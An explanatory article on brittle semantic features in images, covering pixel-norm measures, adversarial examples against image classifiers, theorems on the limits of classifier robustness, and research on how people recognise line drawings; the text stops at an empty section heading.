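# Brittle semantic features in images: meaningful patterns that small changes can erase

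## How small changes to an image are measured

A brittle semantic feature is a pattern that tells people what an image shows and that a small change to the image can remove. It can be a few drawn lines, a faint shape on a grey field, a boat a few pixels wide on a photographed sea, or three marks on a wall that look like a face. Vision scientists study such patterns to learn how little people need to see to recognise something. The patterns also matter in machine learning because engineers often train image classifiers to ignore small changes, and some small changes add or remove the whole meaning of a picture. The size of a change depends on how it is measured, and the common measures give different results.

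If someone draws a cat in thin black lines on a white square, anyone who looks at the square can name the cat. Painting over the lines in white erases the cat but changes only about 4% of the square.

### Images and perturbations as numbers

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of values, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) defines images this way, and defines a classifier as any rule that assigns a label to every possible image. Its theorem on the limits of classifiers therefore covers both neural networks and a person who picks a word from a list, or declines to pick one, for each image.

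A perturbation is the value-by-value difference $\delta = x' - x$ between an altered image $x'$ and the original $x$. When someone draws the cat, $\delta$ is −1 at every pixel under a stroke and 0 everywhere else.

A norm condenses those thousands of differences into one number. Four are in common use:

- L0 is the number of values that change.
- L1 is the total change, ignoring signs.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes.
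- L-infinity is the largest single change.

L1 and L2 are cases of one formula, $\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the formula gives the size of that change, which is L-infinity. L0 is called a norm but isn't strictly one, because doubling every change would double a norm but leaves L0 the same.

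If a pattern changes $k$ values by the same amount $a$, the sum has $k$ equal terms, so the norm is $(k a^p)^{1/p} = a k^{1/p}$. The L1 norm is therefore $ak$ and the L2 norm is $a\sqrt{k}$. L-infinity is $a$, because $k^{1/p}$ approaches 1 as $p$ grows, and L0 is $k$. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) built an experiment on the expression $a k^{1/p}$ in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*.

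### A drawing of 2,000 pixels

Suppose the white square is 224 pixels on each side, a common input size for photo classifiers. It then has 50,176 values. If the strokes of the cat cover 2,000 of them, the drawing takes up about 4% of the image. Solid black strokes change each of those 2,000 values by 1.

Strokes can also be faint. Opacity is how strongly an overlaid pattern replaces what lies under it, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A pattern of value $s$ at opacity $\alpha$ over a background of value $b$ changes that value by $a = \alpha\,|s - b|$. Black strokes on white at 10% opacity therefore give $a = 0.1$, while the same strokes on mid-grey give 0.05.

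| Change to a white 224 by 224 image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawing, solid black | 2,000 | 2,000 | 44.7 | 1 |
| Same drawing at 10% opacity | 2,000 | 200 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Solid black object, 20 by 20 pixels | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Whole image turned black | 50,176 | 50,176 | 224 | 1 |

The last row shows the largest possible change, and the percentages here are relative to it. The solid drawing is 4% of the maximum by L0 and L1, 20% by L2 (because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2), and 100% by L-infinity. Dai and Gifford also note that line drawings are tiny by L0 and L1 but can be large by L2. Fading the drawing to 10% leaves L0 unchanged and divides the other norms by ten. The little object is under 1% of the maximum by L0 and L1, about 9% by L2, and 100% by L-infinity.

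So thin, faint and small patterns are each small by a different set of norms. The 20 by 20 object is a smaller change than the faint drawing by L0, but a larger one by every other norm in the table. Calling a change "small" is therefore incomplete without naming the norm.

Raw sizes are comparable only between images with the same resolution and number of colour channels. In a colour image, each black stroke pixel changes three values instead of one, which raises the L2 of the solid drawing from 44.7 to 77.5. Rendering the same grey picture at twice the resolution quadruples the number of stroke pixels and doubles L2, though the picture looks the same.

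Erasing the cat takes a perturbation of exactly the same size as drawing it, because the two differ only in sign, and reversing all the signs in a perturbation doesn't change any of its norms. Removing an object from a photograph also means filling its place, so the perturbation is the difference between the object and the fill. Removing a grey boat from a grey sea therefore takes a smaller perturbation than removing a black boat from a white sea.

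### Small, hard to see, and meaningless

A change to an image can be called small because its norm is small, because it is hard to see, or because it doesn't affect what the image means. Writers often use one of these as a proxy for another. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks against classifiers and found that 27 measured the attacks by pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth of them assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well.

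Their experiment tested that assumption. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and increased the strength of a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis used the 42 people, of 68, who passed the attention checks. On the cat photograph, two perturbations each altered 288 red values, one at random places across the image and the other around the eyes. Because $k$ is the same for both, every norm rates them as equally large when $a$ is equal. If any norm matched perception, people would notice both at the same $a$, but the median $a$ at which they noticed was 62 steps (out of 255) for the scattered values and 37 for the eyes. On the panda, a perturbation computed to fool a classifier, which changes nearly the whole image, had to reach an L1 about 120 times that of scattered dots before people noticed it. Of the measures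 they tried, the norm with $p = 3$ approximated perception best, but it still left a good deal of scatter. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, still describe the relation between pixel norms and perception as not straightforward. They also avoid plain L0 as a measure of how concentrated a perturbation is, since it counts an invisible change to a pixel the same as a glaring one.

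People can notice a change to an image without changing their minds about what it shows. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The closest pair of different digits by L2 distance is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise added to every pixel of a 4, with an L2 norm of 4.8, is easy to see but leaves a 4 that anyone can read. L0 and L1 distances are also larger for the noise than for the change of digit. L-infinity orders the two changes correctly in this case, since the noise changes no pixel value by more than 0.3 and even the closest pair of different digits by that norm is 0.76 apart.

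Goodfellow takes this as a reason to prefer L-infinity in research, since capping how much any pixel can change prevents anyone from fully drawing or erasing ink. That works for solid ink, but a cap of 0.3 would still let someone draw the cat on blank paper at 30% opacity, which is plainly visible, or erase a cat that was already that faint.

A change can also be large by these norms but hard to see. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the example of a slight shift or rotation of an image, and contrasts it with removing a few important edges, which is small by a norm but can change what people see. In the line drawing, sliding the cat sideways until none of the new strokes overlap the old ones changes 4,000 values, with 2,000 turning black and 2,000 turning white. The L2 norm of that change is 63.2, compared with 44.7 for deleting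 the cat altogether.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the best-known one from a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, and a neural network then gave the image a different label.

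Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that many tiny changes add up. A simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight and sums the results. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, and the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. For weights of equal magnitude, their typical effect is nearer $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 224 times weaker on a grey 224 by 224 image. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for small changes to add up in the same way.

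Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", later preferred to apply it to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or visible. The narrower sense, limited to small changes, is the useful one for comparing sizes. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) studied inputs that are close by a perceptual measure instead of a pixel norm, and found them different in kind from the usual adversarial examples.

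Adversarial training is the standard defence. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error. For each training image, the procedure searches for the perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$ that causes the most error. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that altered image, and repeats. The search is what makes the difference. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it between 86% and 91%.

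A robust classifier is one whose label rarely changes under perturbations up to a set limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary models. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limit is usually an L-infinity of 8/255 or an L2 of 0.5. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, it is usually an L-infinity of 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L-infinity limit correctly labels 93.6% of test images when they are unaltered and 75.28% when they are attacked. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

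An L-infinity limit of 4/255 is about 0.016. The cat at 10% opacity has an L-infinity of 0.1, more than six times as much, so training at this limit does not teach a classifier to ignore it. Only a drawing fainter than about 1.6% opacity would fall within the limit. However, an L2 limit of 4.5 allows a change as large as the faint drawing, and an L0 limit of 2,000 allows the solid drawing to be erased completely. A classifier that kept its label under every change within either of these limits would have to give the blank square and the cat the same label.

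Tsipras and colleagues expect the perturbations used in robust training not to affect people, so they also expect robust classifiers to be closer to human vision. The first expectation is reasonable when the L-infinity limit is small, but it is false in any norm when the limit is large enough. The second does not automatically follow, even at the usual limit. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the category boundaries of robust ImageNet classifiers still differ from people's.

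### Brittle patterns that people cannot read

In this field, the word "feature" already has a well-known meaning that is nearly the reverse of the one used here. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. If each image $x$ has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image, and non-robust otherwise.

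To test whether classifiers rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed CIFAR-10 images so that an ordinary classifier assigned each one to another class, chosen at random. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. A new classifier trained only on these images still labelled 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently matched with the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The changes must therefore contain patterns that people do not notice but that do go with the classes in ordinary photographs.

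Later work refines this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial examples that don't use such patterns and instead exploit quirks of one particular trained model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people recognise, so there is no sharp boundary between the two.

Brittle semantic features are fragile patterns that people use. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a line drawing can be brittle and still easy to understand. Their formal definition does not require non-robust features to be incomprehensible. Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations the adversary may use. If each pixel value can change by at most 4/255 (an L-infinity limit), the black strokes in a line drawing of a cat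 cannot be erased, so the outline is robust. If up to 2,000 pixels can change by any amount (an L0 limit), the strokes can be erased, so the same outline is non-robust even though people can read it easily. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes robust features as having distinguishable edges and non-robust ones as noise, and Borji lists edges and shape among the robust features. These descriptions fit perturbations spread thinly across the whole image, but not changes that erase a few lines completely.

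## A parachute drawing and a proof about all image classifiers

A figure in Dai and Gifford's preprint shows a small line drawing of a parachute on two backgrounds. On a photograph, the drawing adds a parachute to the scene. On random static, it turns a meaningless image into a picture of a parachute. The figure illustrates a theorem about every possible way of sorting images into classes. In every class, with at most one exception, a small change can move nearly any image out of its class. Dai and Gifford apply the theorem to people as well as machines, and conclude that most meaningful images get their meaning from small patterns.

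They presented the result in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, under the title *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*. That version's abstract refers to implications for "vision systems", while the 2021 preprint's abstract names human visual perception. The argument about people below comes from the preprint.

### The theorem and its numbers

Take images that are $n$ pixels wide and $n$ high, with $h$ values per pixel (1 for grey, 3 for colour). Each value has one of $2^b$ evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, where $b$ is the bit depth. Most image files use 8 bits, or 256 levels. The theorem needs two definitions:

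- A class is *interesting* if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images.
- A class is *r-robust* to changes of size $d$ if at least a fraction $r$ of its images keep their label under every change of size $d$ or less.

At most one class can contain more than half of all images, so at most one is too big to count as interesting. Any such class consists mostly of static, because nearly all possible images look like static.

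Dai and Gifford prove that, for every $c > 0$, no interesting class is $2e^{-2c^2}$-robust to $L_p$ changes of size

$$\left(2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n\right)^{1/\max(p,1)}.$$

For L0 and L1 the exponent is 1, so the size of the change grows in proportion to $n$, while the number of pixels grows in proportion to $n^2$. Doubling the width and height of an image therefore roughly halves the share of pixels that have to change.

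For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels and $r$ = 1%, setting $2e^{-2c^2}$ to 0.01 gives $c \approx 1.63$ and a size of $2 + 1.63 \times 224 \approx 367$. So for more than 99% of the images in any interesting class, changing at most 367 pixels is enough to produce an image outside the class. The pixels that have to change differ from image to image. For colour images, 367 pixels are still enough if all three values in each pixel can change.

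A second theorem gives a lower figure for L2 when the bit depth is high. No interesting class is $2e^{-c^2/2}$-robust to L2 changes of size $c + 2n\sqrt{h}/2^b$. For $r$ = 1%, $c$ is 3.26, and at 8 bits the second term is $2 \times 224/256 = 1.75$, so the total is about 5.0. With more brightness levels, the second term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 3.26, however many pixels the image has.

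| Norm | Change that suffices for over 99% of a class | Typical distance between two random images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 367 | about 50,000 | 0.7% |
| L1 | 367 | about 16,700 | 2.2% |
| L2 (8 bits) | 5.0 | about 91 | 5.5% |

In a drawing, 367 pixels are enough for a circle one pixel thick and about half as wide as the picture. Solid black strokes of that length on white paper have an L2 norm of 19, so they meet the L0 figure but not the L2 figure. At about 26% opacity they meet both, since $0.26 \times \sqrt{367} \approx 5.0$. On mid-grey paper, where black ink changes each pixel half as much, the opacity could be 52%. The cat in the previous section took 2,000 pixels, and with that many changes, fewer than one image in $10^{68}$ would be safe.

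The theorem has no useful counterpart for L-infinity. As $p$ grows, the size in the formula approaches 1, the full step from black to white. A simple classifier shows that no much better result is possible. It labels an image by whether one particular pixel is darker than mid-grey. Half of the images in its dark class keep their label even if every value changes by up to 0.25. By L0, the same classifier is as fragile as it could be, because changing that one pixel is always enough to change the label.

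### Why classes have almost no interior

The proof treats images as points in a Hamming graph, a network that joins two images if they differ in exactly one value. The fewest steps between two images is the number of values in which they differ, which is their L0 distance. For images of 3 by 3 pixels, each black or white, the graph has 512 points. Each image is one step from 9 others, and 130 of the 512 are within three steps, counting the starting image.

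Expanding a set of images means adding every image one step away from it. A theorem by L. H. Harper gives the slowest rate at which a set can grow when expanded repeatedly. Dai and Gifford use it to show that 367 expansions make a set of greyscale 224 by 224 images more than a hundred times larger, as long as the expanded set contains no more than half of all such images.

The core of an interesting class is the set of images that stay in the class whichever 367 values someone changes. If the core made up 1% or more of the class, expanding it 367 times would produce a set more than a hundred times larger, with more images than the whole class. This is impossible, because every image in the expanded core is still in the class by definition. The core is therefore less than 1% of the class.

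Bounds in the other norms follow because no value can change by more than 1. A change to 367 values has an L1 norm of at most 367 and an L2 norm of at most $\sqrt{367} \approx 19$. The second proof lowers the L2 bound to 5.0 by using images whose values can vary continuously. It replaces the image with a random point in the small cube of continuous images that round to it, moves at most 3.26 to a point on the other side of the class boundary, and rounds back. The first and last steps each add at most $224/256 = 0.875$ to the distance.

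Dai and Gifford also show that the L0 and L1 figures cannot be much lower. Their example classifier adds up all the values in an image and labels it dark if the total is below half the maximum, and bright otherwise. In a random grey image the total averages 25,088, with a standard deviation of $224/\sqrt{12}$, or about 65. The most robust 1% of dark images are at least 2.58 standard deviations below the threshold, so any change with an L1 norm under about 167 doesn't change their label. A theorem about all classifiers therefore can't give a figure below about 167. The preprint's formal guarantee for this classifier, which avoids the normal approximation, is 53. All of these numbers grow in proportion to $n$, so only the constant could be improved.

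The gap is wider in L2 norm. Brightening about 42,000 pixels by one step out of 255 also adds 167 to the total, but the L2 norm of this change is only 0.8. The example therefore doesn't rule out that the L2 bound of 5.0 is several times too large.

### A person in a room

The theorem holds for every classifier, so it also holds for people if their answers form a classifier in the mathematical sense. Dai and Gifford describe a room with a person and a monitor. For each image shown, the person chooses one label from a list or declines to choose. A program stores the answers and repeats them when an image reappears, so each image always gets the same answer. They point out that someone could build this.

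Dai and Gifford need to assume only that at least half of all possible images get no label, which is true if no label on the list fits static. The labelled images together then form an interesting class, and a small change can turn more than 99% of them into images the person would not label. If having a label stands for having meaning, a small change can erase the meaning of most meaningful images. Reversing the change restores the meaning, so they also conclude that the meaning of most such images arises from "tiny fluctuations".

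They connect this with line drawings, where the number of pixels in a stroke of fixed width grows with the width of the picture, just as the L0 bound does. They also infer that a computer vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to all small changes, since people aren't.

Dai and Gifford acknowledge a gap in this account, since solid line drawings can exceed the L2 bound. The solid cat's L2 norm of 44.7 is nine times the bound at 8 bits, and the bound at very high bit depth stays at 3.26 even for huge images. Fading the cat to 11% opacity would reduce its norm to 5.0, but the theorem guarantees only that some small change exists, not that the change is a faint drawing. They note that people are sensitive to certain small cues, citing a study of faces seen in toast, and leave the L2 case to future work. They also leave open what happens with graded answers, such as how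 sure someone is, because the proof covers only final labels.

### Most possible images are static

The biggest problem with the argument about people is that the theorem counts every possible image equally. If each pixel of a photograph can vary within a window a quarter of the brightness range wide, the resulting noisy versions make up a fraction $(1/4)^{50{,}176}$ of all images, or about one in $10^{30{,}000}$. There are about $10^{29{,}000}$ times as many images of static in which only the 2,000 pixels of a parachute drawing have to stay within such a window.

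So the typical labelled image is static with just enough of a pattern for the person to choose a label, and unsurprisingly, a small change would undo that choice. Photographs are nothing like this, and all the photographs anyone will ever take fit easily into the 1% of exceptions that the theorem allows.

The brightness classifier has the same peculiarity. Its typical dark image is grey static with an average brightness of 0.499, and a change with an L1 norm of 44 makes it bright. A photograph that people would call dark, with an average brightness of 0.25, needs a change with an L1 norm of 12,544. The theorem is true of this classifier, but it doesn't show that darkness is a fragile property of photographs.

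Only the second half of the parachute figure therefore illustrates the theorem. Static with a parachute drawn on it is a typical labelled image, and removing the drawing leaves nothing to label. Removing the drawing from the photograph leaves a photograph of something else, which is still meaningful.

### What is known about photographs

A result about photographs has to start from some account of which images count as photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces them. The generator takes $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into an image. It is smooth in the sense that moving its input by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$. If no class contains more than half of the generated images, the share of them within a distance $\eta$ of another class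 is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

The proof again uses the rapid expansion of sets, this time among the generator's inputs. At $\eta = 2L$ the share is 83%. When images and inputs are scaled to have the same average norm, a typical image has a norm of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. With $L = 1$, a change of this size is about a fifth of the image's norm when $d = 100$ and 2% when $d = 10{,}000$.

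This result is more relevant to the question about meaning because the altered image also comes from the generator. If the generator is good, the change turns one natural-looking picture into another with a different label. The result also extends to pairs of classifiers, one of which could be a person. If the two rarely disagree, most images have a small perturbation that changes both labels, though not necessarily to the same new label.

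Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 inputs on two sets of small photographs and estimated how smooth the generators were. For photographs of house numbers, the theorem then implies that a perturbation with 36% of the image's norm can change the class of at least a quarter of the images. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 10%. Actual neural networks were much more fragile. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of about 0.02% was enough to change the class of a quarter of the images with ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough with an adversarially trained one. The bound would allow a classifier fifty times more robust than the adversarially trained network.

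Applied to people, the result implies that either small perturbations can change what they see in most natural images, or no smooth generator with very many inputs describes natural images. If the second is true, Fawzi and colleagues suggest that generators may need fewer inputs or abrupt jumps between classes. With 100 inputs, the bound is loose enough that people could be robust and a smooth generator could still describe natural images.

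Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that such theorems do not apply to natural images, and cite people as fairly robust classifiers. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. Small volume alone is not enough, because the classes could all occupy the same region. A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and the regions are far enough apart.

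An earlier bound shows how much the crowding matters. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a theorem in which $U$ is the highest density of a class anywhere among the images, with 1 standing for an even spread over all of them. If the classifier assigns less than half of all images to that class, the chance that one of its images is either misclassified or within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of another label is at least

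$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For a class that fills half of the space evenly, $U$ is 2, and the formula gives more than 98% at $\varepsilon = 1$. For a class made of a billion photographs and their noisy versions, as in the calculation above, $U$ is at least $10^{30{,}000}$. The formula then gives a positive number only when $\varepsilon$ is at least about 149, which is more than the distance between two random images.

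Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested how much space real classes occupy by scaling the same photographs to several resolutions, which changed the number of values but not the content. As resolution increased, the region each class occupied shrank exponentially, which is what Pal and colleagues' theorem requires of a class. Neural networks nevertheless became easier to fool. It is still unclear whether this comes from the networks' design or from the way real images fill the space.

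Other researchers have directly estimated how much robustness the data permits. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, found that in most settings the best trained models fell far short of that limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) puts the limit for CIFAR-10 above 93.7% for L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such limits depend on the labels, which purely geometric estimates leave out.

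These estimates are evidence against geometry as the main reason networks fail. They have little bearing on brittle semantic features such as solid strokes, which changes of at most 8/255 per value cannot erase.

### Whether a small norm is a small change

Fawzi and colleagues note that their bounds concern the norm of a perturbation, not its visibility, which is much harder to quantify. Borji objects more generally that a norm treats all pixels the same, whereas people depend more on some pixels than others, especially those on edges and in salient regions. He thinks no single $L_p$ norm can account for all of people's judgements of similarity.

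The objection doesn't affect the theorem. Dai and Gifford prove a statement about norms, and the changes they go on to discuss are plainly visible to people. But the objection does weaken the description of meaning as a tiny fluctuation, which is accurate as arithmetic but misleading about vision. If people recognise a cat mainly by its outline, then erasing the outline removes most of what they were using, however few pixels it takes up.

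One response is to replace norms with a measure based on perception. Kamberov counts two images as close if people cannot tell them apart. Closeness in this sense doesn't carry over along a chain of images. Suppose someone fades the cat from solid black to nothing in 255 equal steps. People would struggle to tell any picture from the next, yet the first shows a cat and the last is blank. Anyone who labels the first "cat" and the last "nothing" has to switch labels somewhere in between, and if all neighbouring pictures look the same, the switch falls between two that people can't tell apart. Some images are therefore unstable even by a perceptual measure. The theorems on expanding sets are about norms, though, so they don't settle whether such images are common.

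Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, use the same kind of boundary to make a broader claim. If images can vary continuously and a classifier uses at least two labels, then some images with different labels must lie arbitrarily close together. This applies to people as well as machines. The claim is much weaker than Dai and Gifford's, since it would hold even if almost every image were far from a boundary.

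Turnbull and Čevora believe that almost no high-resolution image lies near a classifier's boundary, and they recommend sharper images as a protection. Their calculation takes a small ball around a point near the boundary and adds a copy for every shift, rotation and reflection that preserves the label. As resolution rises, the volume of the ball shrinks faster than the number of copies grows. But the boundary is a surface, and the balls around all its points can cover far more than the copies of one ball. The brightness classifier is a counterexample. If its images can vary continuously, about half of them lie within an L2 distance of 0.2 of its boundary at every resolution. The recommendation also conflicts with experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, in which neural networks became easier to fool as images got sharper.

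To show that people are no better than machines, Turnbull and Čevora use well-known collages in which small dogs look like muffins or fried chicken. These pictures are already ambiguous, so a small change can alter what people see. Turnbull and Čevora concede that people don't seem to switch from an obvious example of one thing to another after a small perturbation. Borji points out that creating an image that fools people takes skill, while a single computed step is often enough to fool a network. The cat drawing, however, is unambiguous and easy to erase.

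## Why people recognise line drawings

People can name a line drawing of a cat at a glance, even though it has none of a real cat's fur, colour or shading and has black outlines that real cats lack. Measured by L0, L1 or L2 distance, the drawing is closer to a blank page than to almost any photograph of a cat.

One main explanation is that lines trigger the brain's edge detectors in the same way as the boundaries of real objects. The other is that people see a drawing as a roughly realistic picture of a white object lit from the viewer's position. Either explanation has to fit psychologists' measurements of how well people read drawings.

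### How fast people name drawings

In the best-known comparison, published in 1988, Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju showed people colour photographs and line drawings of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds and recorded how quickly and accurately they named them. Fu et al. (2016) describe the reaction times and error rates as virtually identical. People named the photographs 11 milliseconds sooner, but with a 3.9% higher error rate. Colour didn't help even with objects that have a characteristic colour, such as bananas.

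Biederman (1987) says he relied on naming because someone who names an object must have recognised it, whereas in a yes-or-no task people can learn a trick that happens to tell apart the few pictures in the experiment.

The tie between photographs and drawings could hide a benefit of colour, because edges may be harder to extract from a photograph than from a drawing, as Wurm (1993) points out in *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision*. When Wurm compared colour photographs with grey ones of matched brightness, colour made recognition slightly faster and more accurate. A brain-recording study by Yao, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Distinguishing the roles of edge, color, and other surface information*, also suggests that drawings present edges more effectively than photographs do, at least for telling natural scenes from man-made ones.

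*Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* reports that people take longer to name drawings with narrow lines, and that contrast and exposure also affect naming time. Thinner strokes change the page less, as measured by L0, L1 and L2, so the drawings that can be erased with the smallest changes are also somewhat slower to recognise.

People can also recognise a drawing when many of its lines are missing. Biederman, Ju and Clapper drew 36 objects, from a two-part lamp to a nine-part elephant, and showed some of them with only their largest parts. An aeroplane, for example, might be reduced from nine parts to a fuselage and two wings. People could accurately identify objects drawn with two or three parts from a 100-millisecond exposure.

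Biederman argues that people recognise an object from the arrangement of a few simple volumes, such as cylinders and wedges, which he calls geons. He proposes 36 geons and estimates that two can be joined in an average of about 57.6 distinguishable ways. That gives $36 \times 36 \times 57.6$, or about 75,000 two-part objects, and about 154 million three-part objects. He generously estimates that a person can tell apart 30,000 objects. If these are spread fairly evenly over the possible arrangements, two or three parts are usually enough to identify an object.

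The naming experiments support the idea that a few parts are enough to recognise an object, but Biederman acknowledges that they don't test his particular list of geons. The theory also doesn't explain why people see a line on paper as the edge of a cylinder.

### Whether people learn to read drawings

In 1962 Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported that a child raised almost without pictures could identify objects in line drawings. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, take this to show that people need no training on drawings to recognise them. The finding is also evidence against the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1968 argument that pictures are a system of symbols, like writing, which people would therefore have to learn to read.

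That study tested only one child, but other evidence supports its result. Gustav Jahoda and colleagues repeated the study in 1977 with children from places where pictures were scarce, and John Kennedy and Abraham Ross tested the Songe people of Papua in 1975. Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, adds that infants and chimpanzees can also understand line drawings.

However, Hertzmann notes that the studies of untrained viewers don't seem to have included drawings that depend on interior edges, such as the three lines that meet at the near corner of a cube, so people may need to learn to read those. He also allows that people might learn to read all drawings, but very quickly, because drawings have so much in common with ordinary scenes. Viewers who correctly name the first drawing they see can't have needed years of lessons, but it is harder to rule out that they learned within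 minutes.

### What happens in the brain

Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023), in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images*, tested whether the brain takes longer to recognise drawings than photographs, as it might if drawings were a kind of code it had to decipher. They showed people 48 objects, each as a colour photograph, a detailed line drawing and a much simpler sketch that distorted some of the contours. They scanned 23 people with fMRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 22 with MEG, which shows when. They then trained a program to tell from the brain activity which of two objects a person was looking at.

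The program's accuracy on the MEG recordings peaked 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, whether it was a photograph, a drawing or a sketch. A program trained on responses to one kind of picture also worked on responses to the others, again best at about 100 milliseconds. Singer and colleagues found no sign of extra processing for drawings. If anything, photographs were processed more, since they produced the strongest MEG signal and sketches the weakest. Colour and texture may explain the difference.

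These results are weaker evidence about recognition than they first appear. The artist drew each object from its photograph, and there was only one picture of each object in each style, so the program could have succeeded partly by detecting where the outlines fell, without information about what the object was. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that using single examples emphasises such low-level features. Studies of scenes that used several examples per category found that the similarity between drawings and photographs grew stronger, or appeared only, at later stages of processing. Singer and colleagues also showed participants all the pictures beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how the brain handles a drawing seen for the first time.

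### Reading shape from lines

Naming the object in a drawing is different from seeing its three-dimensional shape. *How Well Do Line Drawings Depict Shape?* (Cole, Sanik and colleagues, 2009) measured how accurately people see the shape. Participants saw a small disc with a pin, like a drawing pin, on a picture of an object and turned it until it seemed to lie flat on the surface. The error was the angle between their setting and the true surface. The 560 participants made about 275,000 settings on 12 shapes, each shown as a shaded image or in one of several styles of line drawing.

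A single view doesn't fully determine a surface's shape, because stretching or slanting the surface in depth can leave its picture unchanged. Cole and colleagues corrected for this before calculating the average errors below. Random settings would give an average error of about 42 degrees.

| Shape | Shaded image | Artist's drawing | Computer drawing with ridges and valleys | Outer contours only |
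|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a hole | 12 | 18 | 14 | 26 |
| Flange (a pipe fitting) | 21 | 26 | 22 | 32 |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 25 | 29 | 34 |
| Vertebra | 24 | 38 | 35 | 42 |
| Average of all 12 shapes | 21 | 28 | 27 | 32 |

For about half of the shapes, the best drawing came within 5 degrees of the shaded image. Even skilled artists could not convey smooth, unfamiliar shapes such as the vertebra well, and people who saw only the vertebra's outer contours did no better than chance. People still agreed with one another about as much as they did on shaded images. For every drawing style, their settings were on average 16 or 17 degrees from the typical setting, so a drawing can give many people the same wrong idea of a shape.

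A few strokes can determine which shape people see. The screwdriver's handle narrows and widens along its length. People saw part of it as a plain cylinder when the drawing showed only the outer contours, but the artist's extra lines made them see the changes in curvature. Erasing those lines would change the perceived shape, though people would probably still recognise a screwdriver from the outline.

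### Lines as edges

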